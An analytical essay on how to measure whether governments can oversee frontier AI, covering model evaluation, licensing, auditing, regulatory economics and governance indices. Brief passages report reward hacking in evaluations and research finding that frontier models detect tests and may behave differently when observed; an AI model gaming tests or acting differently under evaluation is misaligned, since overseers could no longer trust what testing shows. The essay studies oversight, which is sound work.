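# Measuring whether governments have the capacity to oversee frontier AI

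## What overseeing a frontier model requires of a government

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and governments have begun to oversee their work. Officials test some models before release, require companies to publish safety documents, and in some jurisdictions can fine those that do not. Doing this well depends on state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do, as distinct from its willingness to do it. This capacity is hard to measure because much of the information officials would need is held inside the companies, and because the models keep improving while agencies are still hiring staff.

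*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are costly general-purpose models that developers use to build many different products. Because this definition is relative, the list of frontier models keeps changing. The report's examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken.

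A law needs a precise way to define which models it covers, and legislators have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into producing a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard; GPT-4 took about a fifth of that. A company can know its compute in advance, whereas a model's capabilities are often discovered only after training, or even after release. But compute is a proxy for capability, and Belfield grants that the approach loses much of its appeal if better algorithms weaken the link between size and ability. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the metric as well as raise the threshold. So before any oversight starts, someone in government has to understand the technology well enough to decide which models to oversee.

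### Evaluating, licensing and auditing

Evaluating a model means testing it directly to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. Licensing a model means requiring its developer to get official permission before developing or releasing it. Auditing means checking a company's records, practices and claims against a standard, which either officials or approved outsiders may do. A government can be competent at one of these without being competent at the others.

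*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an American nonprofit, measures how long and difficult a task AI models can complete. Staff first arrange access, which for an unreleased model means setting up access controls and debugging an unfamiliar interface. They then work on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability in a test. They choose a scaffold (software that gives the model tools and manages its successive steps) and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks until the model stops failing for spurious reasons. Next, they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for roughly 1,000 runs in all. These runs should take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repair. Staff must also check for reward hacks, in which the model gets a passing score without doing what the task intended. The whole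 process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Belfield expected government evaluations to cover dual-use capabilities (those with both civilian and military applications), effects on society, the security of the system and loss of control. Each needs its own tasks and experts. Even METR, a specialist organisation, was behind in the spring of 2026. It had published no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned readers that its limited capacity ruled out complete coverage.

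Licensing adds a decision with legal force. Belfield proposes a sequence in which a company first notifies the government of a planned training run. Later it must submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, the structured argument for acceptable safety that operators of nuclear plants already have to make. The regulator may eventually approve or refuse the run itself. Before release, officials review independent test results and either authorise deployment or require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. A licensing authority also has to catch companies that never apply, so Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive usage reports and that inspections confirm them. Licensing depends on an agreed standard of "acceptably safe", which the regulator must be able to defend to a company that stands to lose a great deal of money from a refusal.

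An audit begins with a standard, either a legal requirement or the company's own published safety policy. The auditor then obtains the relevant records (test results, security arrangements, incident reports), questions the people responsible, compares practice with the standard, and follows up on whatever the company agreed to fix. According to Bommasani and colleagues, outsiders currently know least about how companies acquire data, their safety and security practices, their pre-deployment testing, and the effects of models once in use. They recommend a general approach of "trust but verify", in which companies publish information and independent parties check it.

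How much an auditor can verify depends on terms it may not control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred. But an official who relied on the published version, without the evidence METR had seen, would have to take much of it on trust. The result is information asymmetry, in which the company knows more about its model than the government does.

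### The four inputs

All three tasks draw on skilled staff, computing power, access to information and legal authority, though in different proportions.

A government needs machine-learning engineers, as well as biologists and security specialists who can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, and auditors and lawyers who can turn a finding into an order. AI may take over part of this work, but test design still seems to need people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models came much closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier.

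Computing power matters most for evaluation. Running a model through thousands of attempts at long tasks is expensive, and an evaluator who cuts the attempts short to save money will underestimate what the model can do. Licensing officers and auditors need far less computing power, unless they want to repeat a company's tests.

Access to information is what a company lets an evaluator see and use, which can range from the public product alone to the model's internals and the company's records. Legal authority is the power to demand that access, to forbid a training run or a release, and to punish a refusal. Access that a company grants voluntarily can partly replace legal authority, but the company may later withdraw it, and an agency without legal authority then has no remedy.

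Three public bodies show how differently governments have combined these inputs. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models but has no legal power to demand access to them. CAISSI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then CAISI until 2026. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

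### What state capacity is and how to measure it

Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is "the capacity of the state to actually penetrate civil society" and to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. A Roman emperor's powers were almost unlimited in principle, yet no state before about 1850 could assess and tax incomes at source, as any modern democracy does. Oversight of AI depends mainly on infrastructural power, because a government that can order a laboratory to close may still be unable to tell whether the model inside is dangerous.

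Mann adds that the techniques states use to reach into society, such as literacy, standard weights and measures, and fast communications, develop in society at large and so do not belong to the state alone. AI testing has a similar history, since companies and nonprofits invented many of its methods. Mann also thought capitalist democracies were strong against individuals and weaker groups but "feeble in relation to dominant groups", and a frontier developer has more in common with a dominant group than with an ordinary taxpayer.

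The political scientist Francis Fukuyama took up the infrastructural idea and asked how anyone would measure it. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, defines governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", and deliberately leaves aside whether the rules serve good ends. He considers four kinds of measure:

- Procedural measures record how an agency works, for instance whether it hires and promotes on merit.
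- Input measures, which Fukuyama calls capacity measures, cover resources and the professional training of staff.
- Output measures look at results, such as literacy rates or public health.
- Autonomy measures ask how much freedom politicians leave officials in carrying out a mandate.

Fukuyama argues that too much and too little autonomy both do harm, and that the right amount rises with the competence of the staff. If so, an institute full of specialists should do better with a broad mandate than with a statutory list of tests. Fukuyama also warns against scoring whole countries. Brazil has "islands of excellence" that a national average conceals, and an AI institute could easily be much more or much less capable than the rest of its government.

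Fukuyama rejects output measures because results depend on the society as well as the state. Two governments with equal regulatory capacity can get unequal results because the companies or citizens in one of them are better organised to resist. The argument is sound, but it combines outputs and outcomes, which are worth separating for AI. An output, in the narrower sense, is what an agency itself produces, such as a finished evaluation, a licensing decision or an audit report. An outcome is what changes in the world as a result, such as a company repairing a flaw before anyone exploits it. Fukuyama's objection applies most strongly to outcomes, since a year without an AI disaster may have nothing to do with the regulator. Finished evaluations are at least the agency's own work, and someone can check whether they came in time and whether they missed anything.

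Inputs are the easiest to count, which is why they can mislead. Suppose an agency has a hundred engineers, a large computing cluster, early access to every new model and a statute behind it. It would score very well on inputs. But its tests were designed for an earlier generation of models, its teams need six weeks to adapt them, and companies give it only three weeks before each release. Every report therefore reaches the minister after the model has gone on sale, when it is of almost no use. Now suppose the agency fixes its procedures and finds a serious flaw in time, but the minister declines to delay the release for fear that the company will move abroad. The flawed model still goes on sale, but this time the government lacked the will to act, not the capacity. Fukuyama draws the same distinction in taxation, noting that the United States raised far more revenue during the two world wars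 than in peacetime, so its lower peacetime taxes reflect a preference and not an inability to collect more.

Washington Monthly's *fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013) reported that several scholars thought Fukuyama attended too much to governments and too little to governance by private actors. The same complaint could also be made of the approach taken here. Private evaluators do a good share of AI testing, so a government might reasonably buy skills it lacks, but it would still need enough expertise of its own to judge the quality of their work.

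### The pace that capacity has to match

Fukuyama holds that governments cannot raise capacity easily or quickly. How much that matters depends on how fast the models change, and the most widely used gauge of this is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes with 50% probability. METR times human professionals on software, machine-learning and security tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against human time. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the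 difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs unattended.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons doubled about every seven months on average between 2019 and 2025, though by the end of that period the doubling time was nearer four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now put it at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025; public models now reach up to 27 hours on newly added, harder tasks with checkable answers. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

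METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing looks more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test one possible bias, that METR's stronger human testers may have taken the harder tasks. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the figures for 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes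 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the assumption that equal multiples represent equal progress holds up fairly well, and current models are far beyond the range.

A more serious doubt is whether the estimate holds for ordinary work, which is messier than any benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. The 3.6-month estimate is therefore best read as the pace on well-specified technical tasks. Government evaluators have to set similar tasks, so the estimate is a fair but demanding yardstick for them. At that pace, an agency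 that needs a year to secure its budget and fill its posts would start work on models with ten times the horizon of those it had planned for. Even at the seven-month average of 2019 to 2025, the models would have more than three times the planned horizon.

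## Theory: what a regulator can achieve when the company knows more

Economists and political scientists have modelled regulation under information asymmetry for decades, mostly for older industries such as power and pharmaceuticals. The models apply reasonably well to frontier AI because they depend on who knows what and who can punish whom, not on the product. They separate what staff, computing power, access and legal authority each contribute, and show when more of one cannot make up for a lack of another, though none of them measures a real government's capacity.

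### Deterrence by inspection

Suppose a company finds shortly before release that its model will help users with a dangerous task, and that a repair would delay the launch. It could hide the defect instead. Let *q* be the chance that the government inspects the model, *d* the chance that an inspection finds the defect, and *F* the penalty that follows. A company that cares only about money will make the repair if

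*q* × *d* × *F* > the gain from hiding the defect.

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. In this example, a company would gain $200 million by hiding the defect, and four governments might oversee it. All the figures are invented.

| Government (invented figures) | *q* | *d* | *F* | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak law, weak skills | 0.25 | 0.2 | $400m | $20m |
| Strong law, weak skills | 1 | 0.2 | $800m | $160m |
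| Weak law, strong skills | 0.25 | 0.6 | $400m | $60m |
| Strong law, strong skills | 1 | 0.6 | $800m | $480m |

Only the last government deters the company. A statute can raise *q* by making inspection compulsory and *F* by doubling the fine. Skilled staff and more computing power raise *d* by allowing longer and better tests, and deeper access to the model raises it too. Under the weak law, the expected penalty would be only $100 million even if inspectors found every defect. Under the strong law, they need to find just over a quarter of defects to deter the company. For a body without legal powers, such as UK AISI, *F* is whatever bad publicity and lost trust would cost the company.

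The formula leaves out false alarms. If inspectors condemn a sound model with probability *e*, an honest company faces an expected penalty too, and the incentive to make the repair shrinks to *q* × (*d* − *e*) × *F*. With the strong law and a *d* of 0.3, the expected penalty of $240 million seems to deter the company. But if the agency wrongly condemns one sound model in ten, the incentive falls to $160 million, and hiding is again more profitable than making the repair.

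*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005), a survey of the economics, explains when enormous fines can make up for poor inspection. If penalties have no upper limit, a regulator can audit very rarely, punish severely whenever an audit contradicts the company's report, and come close to the result it would get with full information. Even an imprecise audit is enough if it distinguishes honest from dishonest companies at least somewhat better than chance. If the law caps penalties, this approach no longer works, and the regulator has to pay for frequent audits. Real penalties do have limits, if only because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The argument also assumes that the regulator will carry out the audits it has announced. This can be hard because auditors find nothing when deterrence succeeds, and a finance ministry may then question why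 it is paying for them.

### When the company alone knows its costs

Regulators also need to know what a rule would cost, and companies have good reason to exaggerate. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) derives the best policy for a regulator that sets a monopoly's price and subsidy according to the costs the firm reports. The policy maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' benefit and the firm's profit, without forcing the firm into a loss or giving it an incentive to lie.

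Armstrong and Sappington give a simplified version in which the cost of each unit is either low (*L*) or high (*H*). The regulator thinks the cost is low with probability *k*, and values a dollar of profit at a fraction *a* of a dollar of consumer benefit. If it simply set the price at whatever cost the firm reported, a low-cost firm would report *H* and keep the difference on every sale. The best policy is to set the price at *L* for a firm that reports low costs, and for a firm that reports high costs to set it at

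*H* + [*k* / (1 − *k*)] × (1 − *a*) × (*H* − *L*).

This price is higher than a high-cost firm's true cost. To keep a low-cost firm from claiming to have high costs, the regulator must leave it a profit of (*H* − *L*) times the quantity it could have sold by lying. Economists call this profit an information rent. The higher price reduces that quantity, and therefore the rent. Suppose the two costs are $10 and $14, and *k* and *a* are both one half. The formula then gives a price of $16. If customers buy 30 units at $14 and 20 at $16, setting the price at $16 instead of $14 cuts the rent from $120 to $80.

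AI regulators seldom set prices, but they face the same problem when a developer reports that a safeguard would take six months to build or would severely degrade the model. If the rule is lenient enough for a developer that is telling the truth, one that exaggerates gets more leniency than it needs. A stricter rule does needless harm to the honest developer. Engineers who can narrow the range of plausible estimates reduce both losses, even at an agency that never tests a model itself.

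AI regulators don't normally pay subsidies either. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) removes subsidies from the model and finds conditions under which a simple price cap is the best policy, although the best cap sometimes drives out the firms with the highest costs. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a uniform safety standard, which some developers may be unable to afford to meet.

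Armstrong and Sappington describe a special case in which a regulator can do as well as if it knew everything. The firm's fixed costs are known to be high when its running costs are low, so a firm that exaggerates one has to understate the other. If the two effects are of similar size, the firm gains nothing by lying. Frontier developers may sometimes be in a similar position, since a company that wants officials to think its model is too weak to be dangerous also wants investors to think it is very strong. Officials can compare the two accounts with little effort. The result fails when one incentive is much larger than the other.

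### Whether silence gives bad news away

Other work suggests that a regulator may not need to extract information at all. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a game of persuasion in which a company with something to gain can withhold facts from the official who must decide, but cannot misreport them. Grossman (1981) made a related argument about sellers in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

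Suppose every developer knows its model's score on a safety test. If officials assume that a silent developer has an average score, every developer with a better score will publish it. The average among the silent developers then falls, which gives the best of them a reason to publish, and this repeats until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing. Officials should therefore treat silence as a sign of a very low score, and a developer that expects them to do so will publish its score.

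Disclosure laws would be unnecessary if Milgrom's result always held, but it requires communication to cost nothing and officials to be able to detect withholding. In frontier AI, often neither condition holds. Publication can help competitors, which was Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's assessment of its research, so silence may have an innocent explanation. Officials may also be unable to tell a developer that hid a result from one that never ran the test. Suppose that half of developers have not run it and that scores are evenly spread between 0 and 100. The silent group then includes both untested models and poor ones, and would average about 41 if all were tested. Any developer that scored below 41 does better to say nothing. A developer that expects a low score also has a reason not to run the test.

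Law can fix some of this. If companies have a duty to run a specified test, they can't excuse their silence by saying they never ran it, and letting them disclose results to officials confidentially removes much of the commercial cost. The assumption that companies cannot misreport is harder to satisfy, because officials can rely on a published score only if someone outside the company can check it. Officials also need the power to delay a release or impose a penalty when a company stays silent, because otherwise their scepticism may have no effect.

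### Approval as a decision about when to stop testing

A regulator that licenses products must also decide how long to keep collecting evidence. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who studies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), models drug approval as an optimal stopping problem. Noisy evidence about a drug arrives gradually, and at any moment the agency can approve the drug or wait to learn more. Waiting deprives patients of a treatment that may work, and both they and the company will complain. Approving a bad drug harms people and damages the agency's reputation, and both are hard to undo. The agency should approve the drug once the evidence is good enough that learning more is no longer worth the delay.

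A simple example, again with invented numbers, shows how this depends on skill. An agency believes that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do 200 units of harm to society, and each round of tests causes a delay that does 2 units of harm. A skilled agency finds a danger, if there is one, in 60% of rounds. The first round is then worth 0.10 × 0.6 × 200 = 12 units, far more than the 2 units lost to delay. After each clean result, the danger becomes less likely and the next round less valuable. After three clean rounds, a fourth would be worth less than 1 unit, so the agency approves the model with a remaining risk of about 0.7%. An agency that finds a danger in only 20% of rounds should test for four rounds and, if all are clean, approve the model with a remaining risk of about 4.4%, so it takes longer and still leaves more risk. If it found dangers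 in fewer than 10% of rounds, testing would not be worth the delay.

So review times alone cannot show how competent a regulator is, because a very competent regulator and a barely competent one may both finish quickly. The example also assumes that each round has an independent chance of finding the danger. If every round has the same blind spot, more rounds make officials more confident without giving them new information. Delay also probably matters more for AI than for medicines, because competitors can overtake a model within months, whereas a drug may sell for many years.

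### Capture

Everything so far assumes that officials want to serve the public. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to each of a few firms, while its cost is spread so thinly over everyone else that hardly anyone organises against it. Established firms may even want regulation, since a licence requirement keeps new competitors out. Stigler's view gives reason to be suspicious of an AI licensing system that only the largest developers can afford, especially if those developers asked for it.

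Information asymmetry makes capture more tempting. Armstrong and Sappington describe a model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole in which an official sometimes discovers that a firm's costs are low and can report or conceal this. The firm would lose its information rent if the official reported it, so it will pay up to that amount for silence, which is $80 in the pricing example above. The government can counter this by rewarding officials for damaging findings, but the reward has to compete with the bribe. The prospect of a well-paid job at the company could have the same effect as a cash bribe.

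Carpenter and the historian David Moss replied to Stigler's tradition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection they edited in 2014. They accept that capture happens, but they think it is a matter of degree, that good institutions can limit it, and that scholars diagnose it too readily. To establish capture, they argue, scholars must show what the public interest required, that policy moved from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately brought this about. One reason for caution, from Carpenter's work on approval, is that an agency with no loyalty to industry may still approve established firms' products faster because it already knows more about those firms.

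AI testing agencies face a similar difficulty, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned at the companies that build them. Refusing to hire them would lower *d*. Their career histories are therefore weak evidence of capture. A pattern of decisions that favour their former employers without a technical reason would be better evidence.

### Licensing private regulators

If governments cannot hire enough experts, they might pay for expertise indirectly. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments decide what outcomes regulation must achieve and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. Developers could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but not a laxer one, because a regulator that missed the government's targets would risk its licence. Hadfield and Clark first set out the idea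 in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield is an academic, and Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

Their argument is partly about pay, but they also doubt that government engineers would have the incentives to invent new methods of oversight. A market would draw investors and staff into that work. In one of their examples, about biological weapons, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company (one that attacks a model to find its weaknesses). Government-appointed experts license companies whose work justifies "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts decide what counts as high confidence and revise the standard as they learn.

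Someone in government must still be able to judge the private regulators. This may be fairly easy for self-driving cars, since officials can count accidents. It is harder for AI models, because nobody can count the attacks that a model nearly made possible, and waiting for a real one would defeat the purpose. The example therefore needs an expert group, whose members need much the same skills that the government was short of. The deterrence formula also applies to the private regulator, which gains from carelessness by winning business from developers who want an easy test. Hadfield and Clark concede most of this. They say that governments would still need more technical experts of their own, and they cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had neither legal liability for their errors nor formal government oversight.

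The small number of frontier developers is a further problem. Hadfield and Clark hope that a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies, but they admit that an industry of two or three companies could not support competing regulators. Frontier AI is much closer to two or three companies than to a thousand, so private regulators might not reduce the need for public staff by much.

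Other versions of the proposal do not remove the difficulty. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models these markets with game theory, assumes a government powerful enough to make developers take part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would leave private bodies almost free to choose their methods, subject to government oversight and periodic licence reviews. This would demand a lot of whoever conducts the reviews.

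Still, checking a tester may take fewer people than doing all the tests. Officials could plant a known flaw in a model, give the model to each licensed company and see which ones find the flaw. This would let officials estimate *d* directly, and a small expert team could probably manage it. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for drones, where officials would try to break through a private regulator's safeguards. They also expect competitors to expose one another's lapses. But planted flaws only measure how well testers find the kinds of flaw officials have thought of. Testers who depend on developers for their income may also behave differently when they know no one is checking, a possibility researchers have examined in randomised trials with auditors in other industries. Regulatory markets would therefore let a government do more if it has a few excellent experts, but would help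 little if it has none.

### When officials cannot understand what they are shown

All of these models assume that a competent official who obtains the right information can use it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that frontier AI is undermining this assumption. Rost compares six oversight arrangements, from courts' use of sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments. The sentencing tool is a simple statistical model protected by trade secrecy, so forcing its owner to disclose it would largely solve the problem. Disclosure helps less at the FDA, which can review each AI medical device but has too few reviewers for the more than 1,250 that exist. Rost thinks disclosure may fail altogether for frontier models.

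An official might receive a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) and its complete training logs, and still be unable to work out what the model will do. A model can also recognise a test and change its behaviour. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected evaluations with an accuracy of about 80%. When a model detects a test, the result may not show how it behaves with customers. The companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026), extends the point to delegation. It argues that legislatures can safely hand power to central banks and agencies because they can monitor them and take the power back, and that this stops being true if the agent understands its overseer much better than the overseer understands it.

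In the earlier models, *d* falls towards zero whatever the size of the fine, and further rounds of testing keep missing the same danger. A company could resolve ordinary information asymmetry by disclosing what it knows, but here candour cannot resolve the doubt because the company may not understand its AI model either.

The evidence for a general limit is weaker than the argument for it. Rost was the only person to rate the six arrangements, and acknowledges that the cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The FDA oversees far more sophisticated systems than the sentencing courts do, yet Rost found serious weaknesses on only one of six criteria for the FDA and on three for the courts. Voluntary commitments did worst, with serious weaknesses on all six criteria, but they would be weak even if the models were simple.

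The best reply draws on Rost's own observation that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a system's internal workings. A licensing law can put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a model nobody can explain does not get a licence. Legal authority therefore becomes more valuable as understanding declines, but officials still need grounds for using it. If they learn nothing from tests, they can only rely on what they already believed, and will tend to refuse too many models or too few. They would do better to rely more on evidence that a model cannot easily manipulate, such as a company's security arrangements, its incident records and whether its managers followed their own safety policy. An auditor can check all of these without being able to predict what the model will do.

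## Country indices of state capacity and AI readiness

Theory can help identify what a regulator needs, but not which countries have more of it. For that, officials and journalists often use country indices, which combine many statistics and expert ratings into one score per country. Some indices cover state capacity in general, and several newer ones cover AI.

To build an index, researchers choose indicators, put them on a common scale, give each a weight and add them up. Rescaling is simple. On a survey question with answers from 1 to 4, a score of 2 becomes (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.33. The weights are harder to justify, and they can change the ranking. Suppose one government scores 0.9 for the skill of its inspectors and 0.3 for its published strategies, while another scores 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, the second government scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60. If inspectors' skill counts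 for two-thirds of the total, the first scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.57.

### Estimating something nobody can observe

*Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) estimates from the data how much each indicator should count. It starts from three dimensions of state capacity: extractive (raising revenue), coercive (keeping order and defending the territory) and administrative (making policy, delivering services and regulating business). It uses 21 indicators of these dimensions, including tax revenue, military spending, the frequency of censuses and expert ratings of the bureaucracy. Hanson and Sigman's *State Capacity Dataset* gives estimates for 177 states between 1960 and 2015, a total of 8,254 country-years.

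Nobody can observe capacity directly, so Hanson and Sigman treat it as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects things people can measure. In their model, each indicator *x* for a given country and year is

*x* = *c* + λ × *y* + error,

where *y* is the country's capacity in that year. The constant *c* and the slope λ belong to the indicator and are the same for every country. All the quantities on the right are unknown, but together the 21 indicators narrow down what they can be. If countries with good statistical offices also tend to have good courts and tax collectors, differences in capacity could explain the pattern. An indicator that follows the others closely then has more influence on the scores than a noisy one.

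A computer finds the values by trying a very large number of combinations, returning more often to those that fit the data well. Hanson and Sigman ran five such searches from separate starting points, discarded the early rounds and kept the values from the later ones. The average of these values is a country's score, and their spread shows how uncertain the score is. Hanson and Sigman had at least six indicators for 99% of country-years, with a median of 12, and the spread was wider where they had fewer. The spread reflects only noise in the indicators, not the possibility that the indicators measure the wrong thing.

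Hanson and Sigman also tried to estimate two or three separate dimensions, but only the one-dimensional model consistently produced stable estimates. States that tax well also tend to administer well and keep order, so they could not separate the three abilities in the data. This suggests that a score for AI oversight would be hard to extract from general data, because technical skill in one kind of regulation is much narrower than any of these abilities.

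The single score seems to capture something real. Hanson and Sigman tested it against an earlier experiment in which researchers had posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries. Among countries with the same income per person, those scoring one point higher returned 21 percentage points more of the letters on average, and the wait was about 69 days shorter. But the score has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income per person, so much of the ranking separates rich states from poor ones.

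Few of the 21 indicators have much to do with overseeing a frontier developer. The most relevant rate whether agencies hire on merit, keep their specialists and pay salaries comparable with private firms. But three World Bank ratings, including one on merit and pay, exist for only 72 countries, because development banks use them to allocate cheap loans. They therefore do not contribute to the American or British score. The indicator most strongly correlated with capacity (0.83) is a measure of national statistics that includes whether a country has recent figures on child malnutrition. The number of police officers has almost no correlation with capacity. The data are also old, since Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) ends in 2015, before any government had an AI institute.

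### Government Effectiveness and its margins of error

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators provide more recent figures, rating more than 200 economies on six dimensions from 1996 to 2024. The dimension closest to state capacity is Government Effectiveness, which Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, define as perceptions of public services, the civil service, the making and implementation of policy, and the credibility of a government's decisions. The indicators use 35 sources, of which 14 are surveys of households or firms and 21 are expert ratings. Hanson and Sigman used a different method, but their scores correlate with Government Effectiveness at 0.91, partly because the two measures share some data.

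The World Bank's model also treats each source as a noisy signal of a hidden quantity. A source whose errors have variance σ² gets a weight of

(1/σ²) / (1 + the sum of 1/σ² over all the country's sources),

so more precise sources count for more. The standard deviation of the resulting estimate is one divided by the square root of that denominator. Suppose a country has eight sources, each with an error variance of one-third. The denominator is 1 + 8 × 3 = 25, so each source gets a weight of 0.12, and the remaining 0.04 pulls the estimate towards the world average. The standard deviation is 0.2, and the 90% margin of error is 1.64 times that, or 0.33. With only two sources of the same quality, the margin would be 0.62.

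These margins are large compared with the gaps between leading countries. HistorySaid's page *China* lists Singapore first for Government Effectiveness at 2.26, the Netherlands 15th at 1.50 and China 53rd at 0.68. (The site dates these figures to 2025, though the World Bank's series ends in 2024.) If every country had the margin of 0.33 from the example, those three would be clearly distinct, but the Dutch range would overlap with those of all the countries ranked third to fourteenth, making its rank of 15th very imprecise. Jiang and colleagues find that, across the six indicators, 55% to 69% of country pairs differ by more than their margins of error.

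Even a large reform may not change a country's score by more than the margins of error. Between 2004 and 2024, about 7% of countries' scores improved by that much and about 6% declined. Because so few scores changed measurably in twenty years, the indicator cannot be used to tell whether a government has built a competent testing institute in the last two years.

### The dispute over perceptions

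*Growth and Governance* (2007), by the political scientists Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank, criticizes the Worldwide Governance Indicators, arguing that people who rate governments tend to see good government wherever the economy is growing. Many raters are also businesspeople or investors, who may mark a government down for taxes and regulations they dislike, even if officials administer them competently. Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi, who produced the indicators, replied the same year that Kurtz and Schrank had not shown that these biases distort the scores. They argued that ratings by firms and by households broadly agree, which is hard to explain if business attitudes drive the results.

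The reply is reasonably convincing about businesspeople, but less so about growth, since households also notice when the economy is booming. Hanson and Sigman acknowledge that an expert's opinion of a bureaucracy may depend on how fast the economy is growing. Shared errors would also make the margins of error too small. In the example with eight sources, if half of each source's error variance came from an impression they all share, the true margin would be about 0.65, twice what the formula gives. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding expert ratings that openly draw on existing sources, but the remaining experts may still read the same news.

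The World Bank has always relied on perceptions to measure governance. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) used them for 214 economies, and Jiang and colleagues still defend them. A survey can reveal that officials ignore a law that looks excellent on paper, and governments find opinions harder to manipulate than a checklist of statutes. But these advantages depend on respondents having dealt with the officials they rate. Most firms have dealt with a tax office, but very few people outside the largest developers have seen a government test a frontier model. Anyone else who rated AI oversight would probably be guessing from the fame of the country's AI companies or institutes.

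Kurtz and Schrank's complaint about business preferences applies even more directly to Regulatory Quality, another of the six indicators. The World Bank defines it as the ability to make policies and regulations that promote private-sector development. A government that competently refused to license a dangerous model could score lower as a result.

### What the AI indices count

The broadest AI index is the *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* from the British consultancy Oxford Insights (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). It ranks 195 countries on how far their governments can "harness AI to benefit the public", using 69 indicators grouped under six pillars. Three of the pillars mostly describe adoption and industry: AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, and development and diffusion. A fourth, policy capacity, covers national strategies, the resources behind them and international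 cooperation. The two pillars nearest to oversight are governance, which covers principles and compliance, and resilience, which includes monitoring risks to national security but also coping with the social, economic and environmental effects of AI.

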